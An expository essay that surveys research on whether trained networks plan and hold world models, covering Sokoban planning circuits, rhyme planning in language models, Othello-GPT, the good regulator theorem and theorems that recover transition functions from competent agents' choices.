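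Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for plans inside a trained network. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition is slightly weaker than the three marks of search, because a system could meet it by working on one plan at a time.

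Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it later and from which side, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predicted plans became more accurate with each update of the memory.

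Next they changed the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and added activations to the memory that marked the short route as "never" and directed the player onto the long one. Depending on the layer, the network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases. Random changes of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. Similar changes to the planned path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases. The network clearly acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them was weaker, and consisted of examples in which it seemed to form a route, detect that it was blocked and replace it.

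Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified much of the missing mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. These channels, and others that track the player or combine directions, make up the 59 "path channels". Preventing the path channels from carrying information from one move to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Changing the path channels also controlled the next move better than changing the memory along the vectors found by probes, because the probes had partly relied on channels that only correlated with the plan.

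From the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how a plan develops:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Small groups of weights copy the mark to the next square in the same direction, or, more weakly, around a corner. This extends the route one square at a time.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value spreads back along it and weakens it until another route can take over.
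4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by intervening on the network. On a level with two equally good routes, both appear in the memory at first, and one soon replaces the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active. On another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across a larger sample, this change prevented a plan from fading in 85% of cases for moves far ahead, but in only 49% for moves about to happen. They suggest that negative values also have other functions in the short-term channels.

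The network therefore has alternative routes and a way of choosing between them. Whether it has an evaluation depends on what the strength of a route measures. Strength does not measure length. Taufeeque and colleagues once started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. Normally it chooses a short route because that route connects box and target sooner, so it behaves as though it preferred short routes without storing their lengths.

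Taufeeque and colleagues consider this enough to make the network a learned optimizer of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. The network fits the broader reading of search well, but it fits the 2019 requirement of an explicitly represented objective less well, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score.

The mechanism also has a limited range. The network was trained on 10-by-10 grids. It could solve one specially designed level at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. The numbers that mark a route shrink as it gets longer, and on the largest version the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. A planner written by an engineer would slow down on a large map, but its routes would not fade. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved the level at 40 by 40. This supports their account of how plans grow,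 but plans fade again on much larger levels, and stronger multiplication can leave a plan stuck in a loop.

### Rhymes and written-out reasoning

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they plan, because the last word of a line has to match a word much earlier in the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found that before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku begins a line, it identifies several words that could rhyme at the end, and that these words shape how it builds the line. The model therefore has several candidate rhymes, but this doesn't show that it judges which of the possible lines would be best.

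Later work suggests that other models often rhyme without planning in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, the first line of a couplet. A model given a line ending in "fright", for example, might end its own line with "night". In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme word from activations at the line break, before the model had written anything. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme, although the estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, replacing the activations had almost no effect.

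Those models responded instead when Ma and Rui patched the word "fright". They seem to refer back to it when producing a rhyme, much as the feedback robot checks the charger's position before every move. The probes had found information at the line break that these models do not use there. Even in Gemma, the switch shows only that the line break carries the sound to match. A model could store the requirement "rhyme with fright" without having chosen a word, let alone compared several.

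*What's the plan?* (2026), which tested 23 open models, sets a higher standard for planning. The model's representation of a coming word must affect whether that word appears, and the model must also choose the preceding words to make it more likely. For instance, a model heading for "elephant" should write "an" rather than "a". This is a good test of whether a plan guides the text, but a model could pass it while considering only one plan.

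Signs of planning can also grow stronger for reasons largely unrelated to foresight. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses the activations of two models to predict later items in a random sequence they are generating. The predictions were much less accurate for more distant items, but improved as the models generated more output. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the output settling into a pattern, which makes later items easier to predict.

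All of this concerns what happens before a model writes anything. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, and may propose an approach, find a fault in it and try another. Bush and colleagues mention this self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. Sandmann and colleagues go further, describing the language model in such systems as guiding a search through possible chains of thought.

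On the broader reading, written reasoning is a search if it contains several options with a verdict on each, and the answer depends on those verdicts. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the text. The second needs a test similar to patching, in which one changes "this approach fails" to "this approach works", lets the model continue, and sees whether its answer changes. If the answer was effectively fixed before the writing began, the edit should make little difference. Even if the answer does change, the system that searches is the network together with its growing text. A single pass through the network may involve no search, just as the Leela engine searches whether or not its network does.

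Of these cases, the Sokoban network comes closest to meeting all three criteria, because researchers could trace the routes it discarded as well as the one it took.

| System | Several candidates | Evaluation | Choice depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network without tree search | Some evidence, in positions with two close moves | Indirect evidence | Partly, since other preferences can override it |
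| Sokoban network | Yes, routes that grow in parallel | Yes, though only as the strength of a route | Yes, shown by intervention |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhyming | Yes, several possible rhyme words | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhyming | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown, though the stored rhyme affects the line |
| Written-out reasoning | Often visible in the text | Often visible in the text | Needs testing by editing the text |

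## What counts as an explicit model of the world?

A search needs something to search on, such as the map on which the grid planner compares routes. The Sokoban network likewise needs some record of where the walls are to abandon a route that runs into one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea that living things carry "working models" of their surroundings back at least to Kenneth Craik in 1943. Researchers have since applied the phrase "world model" to very different things, including video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the phrase's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

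### States, transitions and causes

Suppose a robot works in three rooms in a row. At night, a timer locks the door between the middle and right rooms and turns on a red lamp. The robot senses which room it is in and whether the lamp is on, and it can move left or right.

A representation of the present state might record that the robot is in the middle room and the lamp is on. The robot could consult this record while its sensors were off, but the record doesn't include what would happen if the robot moved.

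A transition function fills that gap by giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. This example has six states (three rooms, with the lamp on or off) and two actions, so the function consists of 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 probabilities, most of them zero. If the robot moves right from the middle room, it reaches the right room when the lamp is off and stays where it is when the lamp is on. By chaining such predictions, the robot can work out during the day that two moves right will take it from the left room to the right one.

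Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" in this sense and explicitly set it apart from a representation of the state alone. For them, a world model is any estimate P̂ of the true transition probabilities P with a bounded error:

|P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε,

where *s* is the present state, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state and ε the largest error allowed.

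Suppose the lamp is on, and we want to know whether unscrewing the bulb would let the robot through the door. In all the robot's past experience, the door was open whenever the lamp was off, so a transition function learned from that experience predicts that the robot would get through. A causal model that represents the timer as the cause of both the light and the lock correctly predicts that the door would stay locked.

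The engineer could repair the transition function by adding the lock to the states and "unscrew the bulb" to the actions. It would then give the right answer to this question, but it still couldn't predict what happens if someone jams the timer, because a transition function covers only the actions on its list. A causal model covers a change to any part of the world that it represents, whoever makes the change.

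Current definitions of a world model differ. Zhu includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics" and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. All three systems meet this definition. Zhu separates passive models, which learn how things tend to unfold, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the environment responds to an action. A passive model of the three rooms might predict that the lamp will come on at dusk but nothing about the robot's moves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a stricter standard for a useful model, which must predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. It also criticises a popular division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners. One internal model could produce images, predicted states or proposed actions,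 so its outputs aren't enough to define what it is.

A system can pass Rice's test without a full causal model. A transition function over the system's own actions supplies the counterfactuals that Issawiki requires, because it covers the moves the robot won't make as well as the one it will. A record of the present state or a passive forecast doesn't supply them.

### Choice machines

Rice's gloss refers to Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence theorist whose book *Good and Real* (2006) contrasts "situation-action" machinery with "prediction-value" machinery. Dennett, crediting Drescher, explained the difference in an interview with Reason magazine. A situation-action machine is like someone who carries a list of rules in a wallet and follows it at each decision without knowing why. A choice machine, which uses prediction-value machinery, predicts the outcome of each of its options and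 chooses by how much it values those outcomes. Of the grid robots, the feedback robot and the copied table are situation-action machines, and the planner is a choice machine.

In the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher describes a simulated creature with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The simulation is deterministic, so the program fixes the creature's move from the start. The creature still computes that it would fall if it went towards the cliff, and it never goes there because of this computation. Its prediction is counterfactual because it concerns an event that never happens in its world.

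Rice points to the term "subactivation", which is roughly Drescher's name for how a machine can consider such a possibility. The machine simulates an action and its result without performing the action. The simulated fall has to be active enough to influence the choice, but it must not trigger the movement or be mistaken for sensory input. A creature that could not tell simulation from perception would respond to every danger it imagined as though it had already happened.

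A machine can have more than one kind of counterfactual. Drescher thinks that the best-known formal accounts of "what would be the case if", by David Lewis and Judea Pearl, are not necessarily the right ones for making choices. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it foresaw that the player would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal model predicts that taking both boxes adds $1,000, since the choice can't change the contents. Drescher wants the player to reason that if she took only the opaque box, it *would* contain the million, though he concedes that he has no full theory of this relation. Two machines could therefore both have counterfactuals in Rice's sense and choose differently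 in Newcomb's problem, even though they would agree about where each move leads in the three rooms.

### What "explicit" adds

The copied table contains a lot of information about the floor. Its moves avoid blocked squares, so someone who studied enough entries could work out how the squares connect. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an approximate transition function. But the table holds this information very differently from the planner's map, and a definition of "explicit" has to capture that difference.

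In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), Dennett says that a system represents information explicitly if it contains a physical structure that belongs to an interpretable system of symbols and is located where it can affect what the system does, and if the system has some mechanism for reading it. A map in memory that no program ever reads would not qualify. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Dennett's third category, tacit knowledge, is know-how built into the machinery. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without containing any statement of the laws of arithmetic. The planner's map is explicit, and the length of the shortest route is implicit until the planner computes it. The feedback robot's grasp of how to approach a charger is tacit.

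David Kirsh objected in "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) that we rely too much on the picture of words on a page when we judge what is explicit. He argued that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get at the information and use it. A robot without the key can't use an encrypted map, even if the map has a tidy structure and a definite place in memory. On this view, explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the question. With a phone book sorted by name, you can find Ann Miller's number in seconds, but finding out whose number ends in 4471 could perhaps take days.

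An explicit model should also serve more than one purpose. The planner can use the same map to reach the charger, to visit every corner or to report which squares are blocked. If the engineer marks one more square as blocked, every plan that would have crossed it changes, whatever the goal. To put the same fact into the table, its author would have to rewrite the entry for every history in which the robot was about to enter that square. Researchers can therefore test a system whose design they don't know by changing what looks like the model in one place and checking whether the behaviour changes everywhere it should.

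A system can have some marks of explicitness without others. Zhu describes how a single network could learn the joint probabilities of actions and observations. It could then work as a policy by predicting the next action from the situation. It could also predict the next observation from the situation and an action, or infer which action led from one observation to the next. Such a network serves many purposes and responds quickly, but it need not have a separate part identifiable as the model. It would probably meet Kirsh's standard, but to show that it met Dennett's, someone would have to find the structure that the rest of the network reads.

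### The good regulator theorem

Perhaps any system that does its job well enough must contain a model, whether or not its designer intended one. The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seemed to prove this in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator, in their sense, is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

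In their set-up, a system is in some state *S*, the regulator makes a response *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(*Z*) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*).

Entropy measures unpredictability, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

The proof is short. Suppose the system has two equally common states. In one, the regulator always brings about outcome *a*. In the other, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to *a* and one that leads to *b*. Outcome *a* then occurs 75% of the time, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.81 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to *a*, the entropy would be zero. In general, spreading a state's probability over several outcomes always leaves the entropy higher than the best single outcome would, so an optimal regulator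 brings about just one outcome in each state. Where several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*), which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by calling it a model.

Suppose water flows into a tank at a varying rate, and the tank has a drain that can carry away more than ever comes in. A regulator that always leaves the drain open keeps the tank empty, so the entropy of the water level is zero and the regulator is optimal. It never responds to the inflow, but it still counts as a model of the tank because a constant response is a function of the tank's state. "Good" here means only that the outcome has low entropy, and so is predictable, whether or not anyone wants it. The regulator also never has to infer anything, because its response may depend directly on the system's true state.

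Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), changed the set-up to make the conclusion more meaningful. His regulator receives data *X* about the state *S*, which it doesn't see, and stores a summary *M*. It then learns which task *Y* it faces and must respond using only *M* and *Y*. The argument also covers regulators that maximise expected utility, so it doesn't need the odd assumption that regulators prefer predictable outcomes.

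Suppose a delivery note makes a parcel 50% likely to be in the left room, 30% in the middle and 20% in the right. The robot reads the note and then loses it. If its only task will be to look in the likeliest room first, it can store just "left". If it may later have to accept or refuse a bet on any room at any odds, it needs the whole distribution. Wentworth's theorem generalises this. Suppose that whenever two sets of data support different probabilities for the state, some possible task requires different responses to them. Then *M* must differ between the two sets, and the smallest adequate *M* is equivalent to P(*S* | *X*), the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the state after seeing the data.

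No constant regulator can pass that test, so the repair works. But it guarantees a representation of the state, and yields a transition function only if *S* is defined to include facts about how the world responds to actions. It also constrains which information the regulator keeps but not the format, so an encrypted *M* would do as well as a readable one, provided the regulator could use it.

### Using the world as its own model

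The repaired theorem also assumes that the data are no longer available when the task arrives. Rodney Brooks built robots for which this is false. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, by looking again whenever it needs to know something. His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, and Allen had no central map. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected soda cans from desks. The part that drove Herbert up to a can sent no message to the arm, which began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped.

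Brooks anticipated the objection that such robots do have representations, only implicit ones. He granted that, with a suitable mapping, one could interpret the numbers passing between a robot's parts as standing for something, but he saw little reason to call them representations. In Dennett's terms, Herbert's knowledge is tacit.

Kirsh replied to Brooks in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991). He accepted that a surprising amount of competent activity may need no concepts, but thought Brooks's approach would fail when the present scene does not determine what to do, as in predicting another agent's actions or responding to something the system cannot sense. The lost delivery note is a small example. The robot would not need to remember the odds if it could see the parcel, but its only evidence has vanished, so it must have stored something.

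Model-free agents learn to act without being given a model or told to build one. Richens and colleagues write that the success of these agents has largely confirmed Brooks's view, but they also point to growing evidence that such agents form implicit models anyway. The Sokoban network is one such agent.

### Looking for a model inside a network

The best-known early evidence came from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network similar to a language model, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of previous moves. The network was not given the board or the rules. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

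To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from its activations. The probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for probes on a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.7 to 0.1. It worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, so memorized training positions could not explain the result.

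These results are strong evidence that the network represents the state and uses that representation. The form of the representation was less clear, because simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, had done little better on the trained network than on a random one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked very well when they tested whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is what the network stores, rather than whether it is black or white. This fits Kirsh's view that explicitness depends on the question. Richens and colleagues cite the Othello work as an example of representing the state alone. An outsider could use the network to predict the effect of a move by adding the move to the list and reading the board again, but the network has no goal that would give it a reason to compare moves in this way.

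A network can also pass a probe test while its picture of the world is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and probes could usually recover the current intersection. The researchers then added two tests:

- If two different routes lead to the same intersection, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
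- If two routes lead to different intersections, the network should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

Networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes did badly on both. They usually treated two routes to the same place as though they led to different places. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted one network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that passed over others. These flaws hardly mattered on ordinary trips. But when the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed only about two thirds of trips correctly, down from almost 100%. Detours lead to places that shortest routes seldom reach, so the network failed to predict the results of unusual actions, which is what a planner most needs a model for.

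The training data made a large difference. A network trained on random walks through the city did much better. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games came close to a perfect score, while a version trained on championship games did poorly. Skilled players, like taxi drivers, leave most of their options untried, which may be why a network that learns from them can predict well without a coherent model of the other options.

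In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. They trained one on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets accurately, then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the forces acting on them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. This counts against an explicit model in Kirsh's sense, which requires that information take little computation to use, because the network couldn't readily apply its information to a closely related task. It may still have had some representation of force that the further training failed to use. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a similar risk in video generators,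 which can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if they fail to track hidden states or the effects of an intervention.

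## Does competent behaviour show that a system has a world model?

Probes and interventions require access to a system's internals. An observer who sees only behaviour needs an argument that the system could not act so well without a model. The good regulator theorem doesn't provide this argument, since a drain left permanently open satisfies it. Richens and colleagues give a stronger argument, which depends on the system being competent at many goals rather than one.

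Success at a single goal is weak evidence that a system has a world model. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. A policy that pursues one fixed goal and chooses each action from the current state alone is one of 5²⁰ possible policies, so identifying it gives at most about 46 bits of information, far too few to determine 2,000 probabilities. We can learn much more from a policy that takes a goal as input and acts well on thousands of different goals.

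### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent, which excludes games such as Sokoban. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, meaning that the agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

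The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

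A failure rate, δ, measures the agent's competence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

From the policy of any such agent with *n* greater than 1, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

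|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives:

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

In the last row, an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent still reveals as much at depth 5,001 as a perfect agent does at depth 51. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals must have accurate knowledge if its success rate never falls below its guaranteed share of the best possible rate.

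Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Such an agent may behave exactly as if the transition were impossible. Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

### Reading a probability from a choice

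The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets on how often something will happen. Suppose that the door between the middle and right rooms no longer has a timer but sticks at random, so that moving right from the middle room works 70% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure offers the robot, which starts in the left room, two alternatives:

- Move right first. Then try the door ten times, and get through at most *k* times.
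- Move left first. Then try the door ten times, and get through more than *k* times.

The first move commits the robot to one alternative and shows the observer which one it has chosen. After each attempt, the robot returns to the middle room and tries again. It can't affect how often the door sticks, so its chance of success depends only on *k* and the 70%.

When *k* is 6, the robot has a 65% chance of getting through more than six times, so it should move left. When *k* is 7, it has a 62% chance of getting through at most seven times, so it should move right. The robot's choice switches at seven out of ten, so the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the average.

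A less competent agent may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Moving right when *k* was 5 would give it a 15% chance of success, compared with 85% for the alternative.

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the door and one for the result, and the first move adds another, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Similarly, 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51, and 2,500 make one of depth 5,001. The observer recovers the full transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof uses only a small family of these either-or goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of depth *n*.

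A robot like Brooks's, which looks again whenever it needs to know something, can't make this choice well, because it has to commit before the ten attempts happen. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that starts out knowing nothing and learns by trying the door, even if it later becomes very good.

Richens and colleagues' procedure derives a world model from a policy and its goals. They compare it with two older procedures, planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

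### Agents that look only one step ahead

At depth 1, the bound is useless, and a second theorem shows that no better proof could fix this. An agent whose goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action need not have a world model, even if it acts perfectly, and no procedure can extract any bound on the transition probabilities from its policy.

To see why, suppose the robot's two moves always have identical effects. Whatever state it has to reach next, both moves are equally good, so any policy is optimal. This is true whether the moves open the door 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't tell from the policy which world the robot is in.

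In worlds where the actions do differ, the agent must know which action is most likely to produce each desired result, but not how likely. For a longer goal, it must also know something about how likely each result is, because it has to compare the chances of different series of events, which depend on those probabilities.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Real agents may do well at most goals of a given depth and fail completely at a few. Their worst-case failure rate is then 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. To see whether the procedure still works for such agents, Richens and colleagues tested it in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents'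 choices.

The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

The remaining error probably came from the agents rather than the procedure. Ten thousand random steps provide about 100 observations of each state-action pair. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, so the procedure seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

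However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can find a model known to be there, using only the agent's choices. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Changing the world instead of the goal

The 2025 theorem varies the goal in a fixed world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead keeps the goal fixed and varies the world, and its result applies to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions.

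Suppose the door has its timer back, and a robot that sees only the lamp must say whether the door is locked. Someone then either unscrews the bulb or jams the timer, and the robot is told which. To answer well in both cases, it must know that the timer controls the lock and that the lamp only indicates whether the door is locked.

The theorem generalises this to a large set of changes. Each one alters a variable, for example by fixing or shifting its value, without regard to the others, and the set includes random mixtures of such changes. Competence here means low regret, which is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best policy. If an agent makes the best decision after every change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that bear on its utility. If its regret is small but not zero, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion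 to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The proof again relies on a switch in the best decision, this time found by adjusting the mixture of changes.

The result holds for almost all decision tasks of this kind. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of a quantity and the agent cares only about its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to achieve low regret after such changes.

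Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed worlds takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. A transition function is enough for pursuing new goals, even though it may not show whether one variable causes another that changes at the same time. But the causal theorem doesn't cover most of what we ordinarily call agents, because their actions change the state of the world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequential decisions in 2025. The 2026 paper also drops the assumption that the agent is told which world it is in. The agent must work this out from its own experience, so its memory has to hold whatever it knows about the world.

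### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed a deterministic agent that fully observes its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts at random can partly hide what it knows. If it always tosses a coin between the two alternatives, it achieves at least half the best possible success without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, which forces the agent to favour the better alternative whenever the gap is large enough. The observer looks for the value of *k* at which the more probable first move changes. This method is somewhat less accurate. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, no failures and 25 attempts, the guaranteed error is 0.18 instead of 0.1. With 2,500 attempts, it is about 0.012 instead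 of 0.01.

The result for hidden states is weaker than it seems. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually try the door ten times, and it does not need to know when it has done so. Its only intelligent decision is the first move, for which it has to know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd and attributes it to defining the goals by the true states rather than by what the agent observes. If all states look alike and the goals concern only observations, a perfect agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent is penalised for taking too long. So the theorem doesn't yet establish what an agent with limited senses must know to pursue goals that it can recognise as achieved.

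The third extension simplifies the goals. The original either-or goals are short to describe, but written out in full they list every possible order of successes and failures. With 25 attempts, there are 2²⁵ orders, or about 34 million. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "get through the door three times in a row" or "fail once". If the door opens 70% of the time, three successes in a row have a 34% chance and a single failure has a 30% chance, so a perfect robot chooses the three successes. It would not choose four in a row over a single failure, because four successes have only a 24% chance. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

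*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different condition, requiring only good average performance over a range of tasks rather than a minimum level on every task. Its theorems also cover random policies and hidden states. An agent that can't see the full state must have a memory that works like a set of beliefs to achieve low average regret. Testing average performance is closer to how people test real systems, and it fits the 2025 experiment, in which the average failure rate was informative even though the worst one was not.

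### Knowledge in pieces

Most systems are competent in some situations but not others. The taxi-route networks of Vafa and colleagues handled ordinary trips almost perfectly but often failed after detours. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such uneven competence is unavoidable for any agent in a large world, and that it is therefore a mistake to ask for a guarantee covering every goal.

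They prove that an imperfect deterministic policy that responds only to the present state and the goal will exceed any failure rate below 1 once the goals become deep enough, because small losses compound. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on one stretch, and has to repeat that stretch 500 times, succeeds only 0.7% as often as the best agent. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but the theorem's condition becomes harder to meet at the depths where the recovered model would be most accurate.

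Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They use goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and test whether the agent prefers to make it happen exactly *r* times or exactly *r* + 1 times. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, they can recover the transition's probability from its choices with an error of order 1/*n* + δ. In one of their examples, at depth 100, their bound on the error is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% for the 2025 bound.

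The new bound isn't always tighter than the 2025 bound. The 2025 bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, but the new bound has a second term that doesn't. For a failure rate of 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, the 2025 bound becomes tighter somewhere past depth 500.

Lu and colleagues illustrated the method with an agent in a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal path. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent planned with an explicit model, as in the 2025 experiment, so the result shows that certification can find the accurate parts of such a model.

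Certification requires the true probability of the transition, or a reliable estimate from a simulator or recorded data. It can therefore check what an agent knows about a familiar environment, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one. An agent's behaviour reveals still less when it performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that one can always construct a false world in which the same failing policy would count as competent. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent might infer that false world instead of the real one. The observer also can't tell whether the agent failed because its model was wrong or because it planned badly with a good one.

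The original theorem has a related practical problem. To verify an agent's failure rate, a tester has to know how often the best possible agent would succeed, which usually depends on the transition probabilities. The tester wouldn't need to know this if the agent succeeded almost every time, since no agent can exceed 100%. But near the switch, where the choices are most informative, even a perfect agent succeeds only a little more than half the time (62% in the door example when *k* is 7). The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what broad competence requires than for testing whether a particular system has a model.

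### Encoded is not the same as used

The conference version of Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) was titled *General agents need world models*. A later version replaced "need" with "contain", which suggests that the model is a component inside the agent. The theorem supports a weaker claim. Richens and colleagues write that it proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that it doesn't establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

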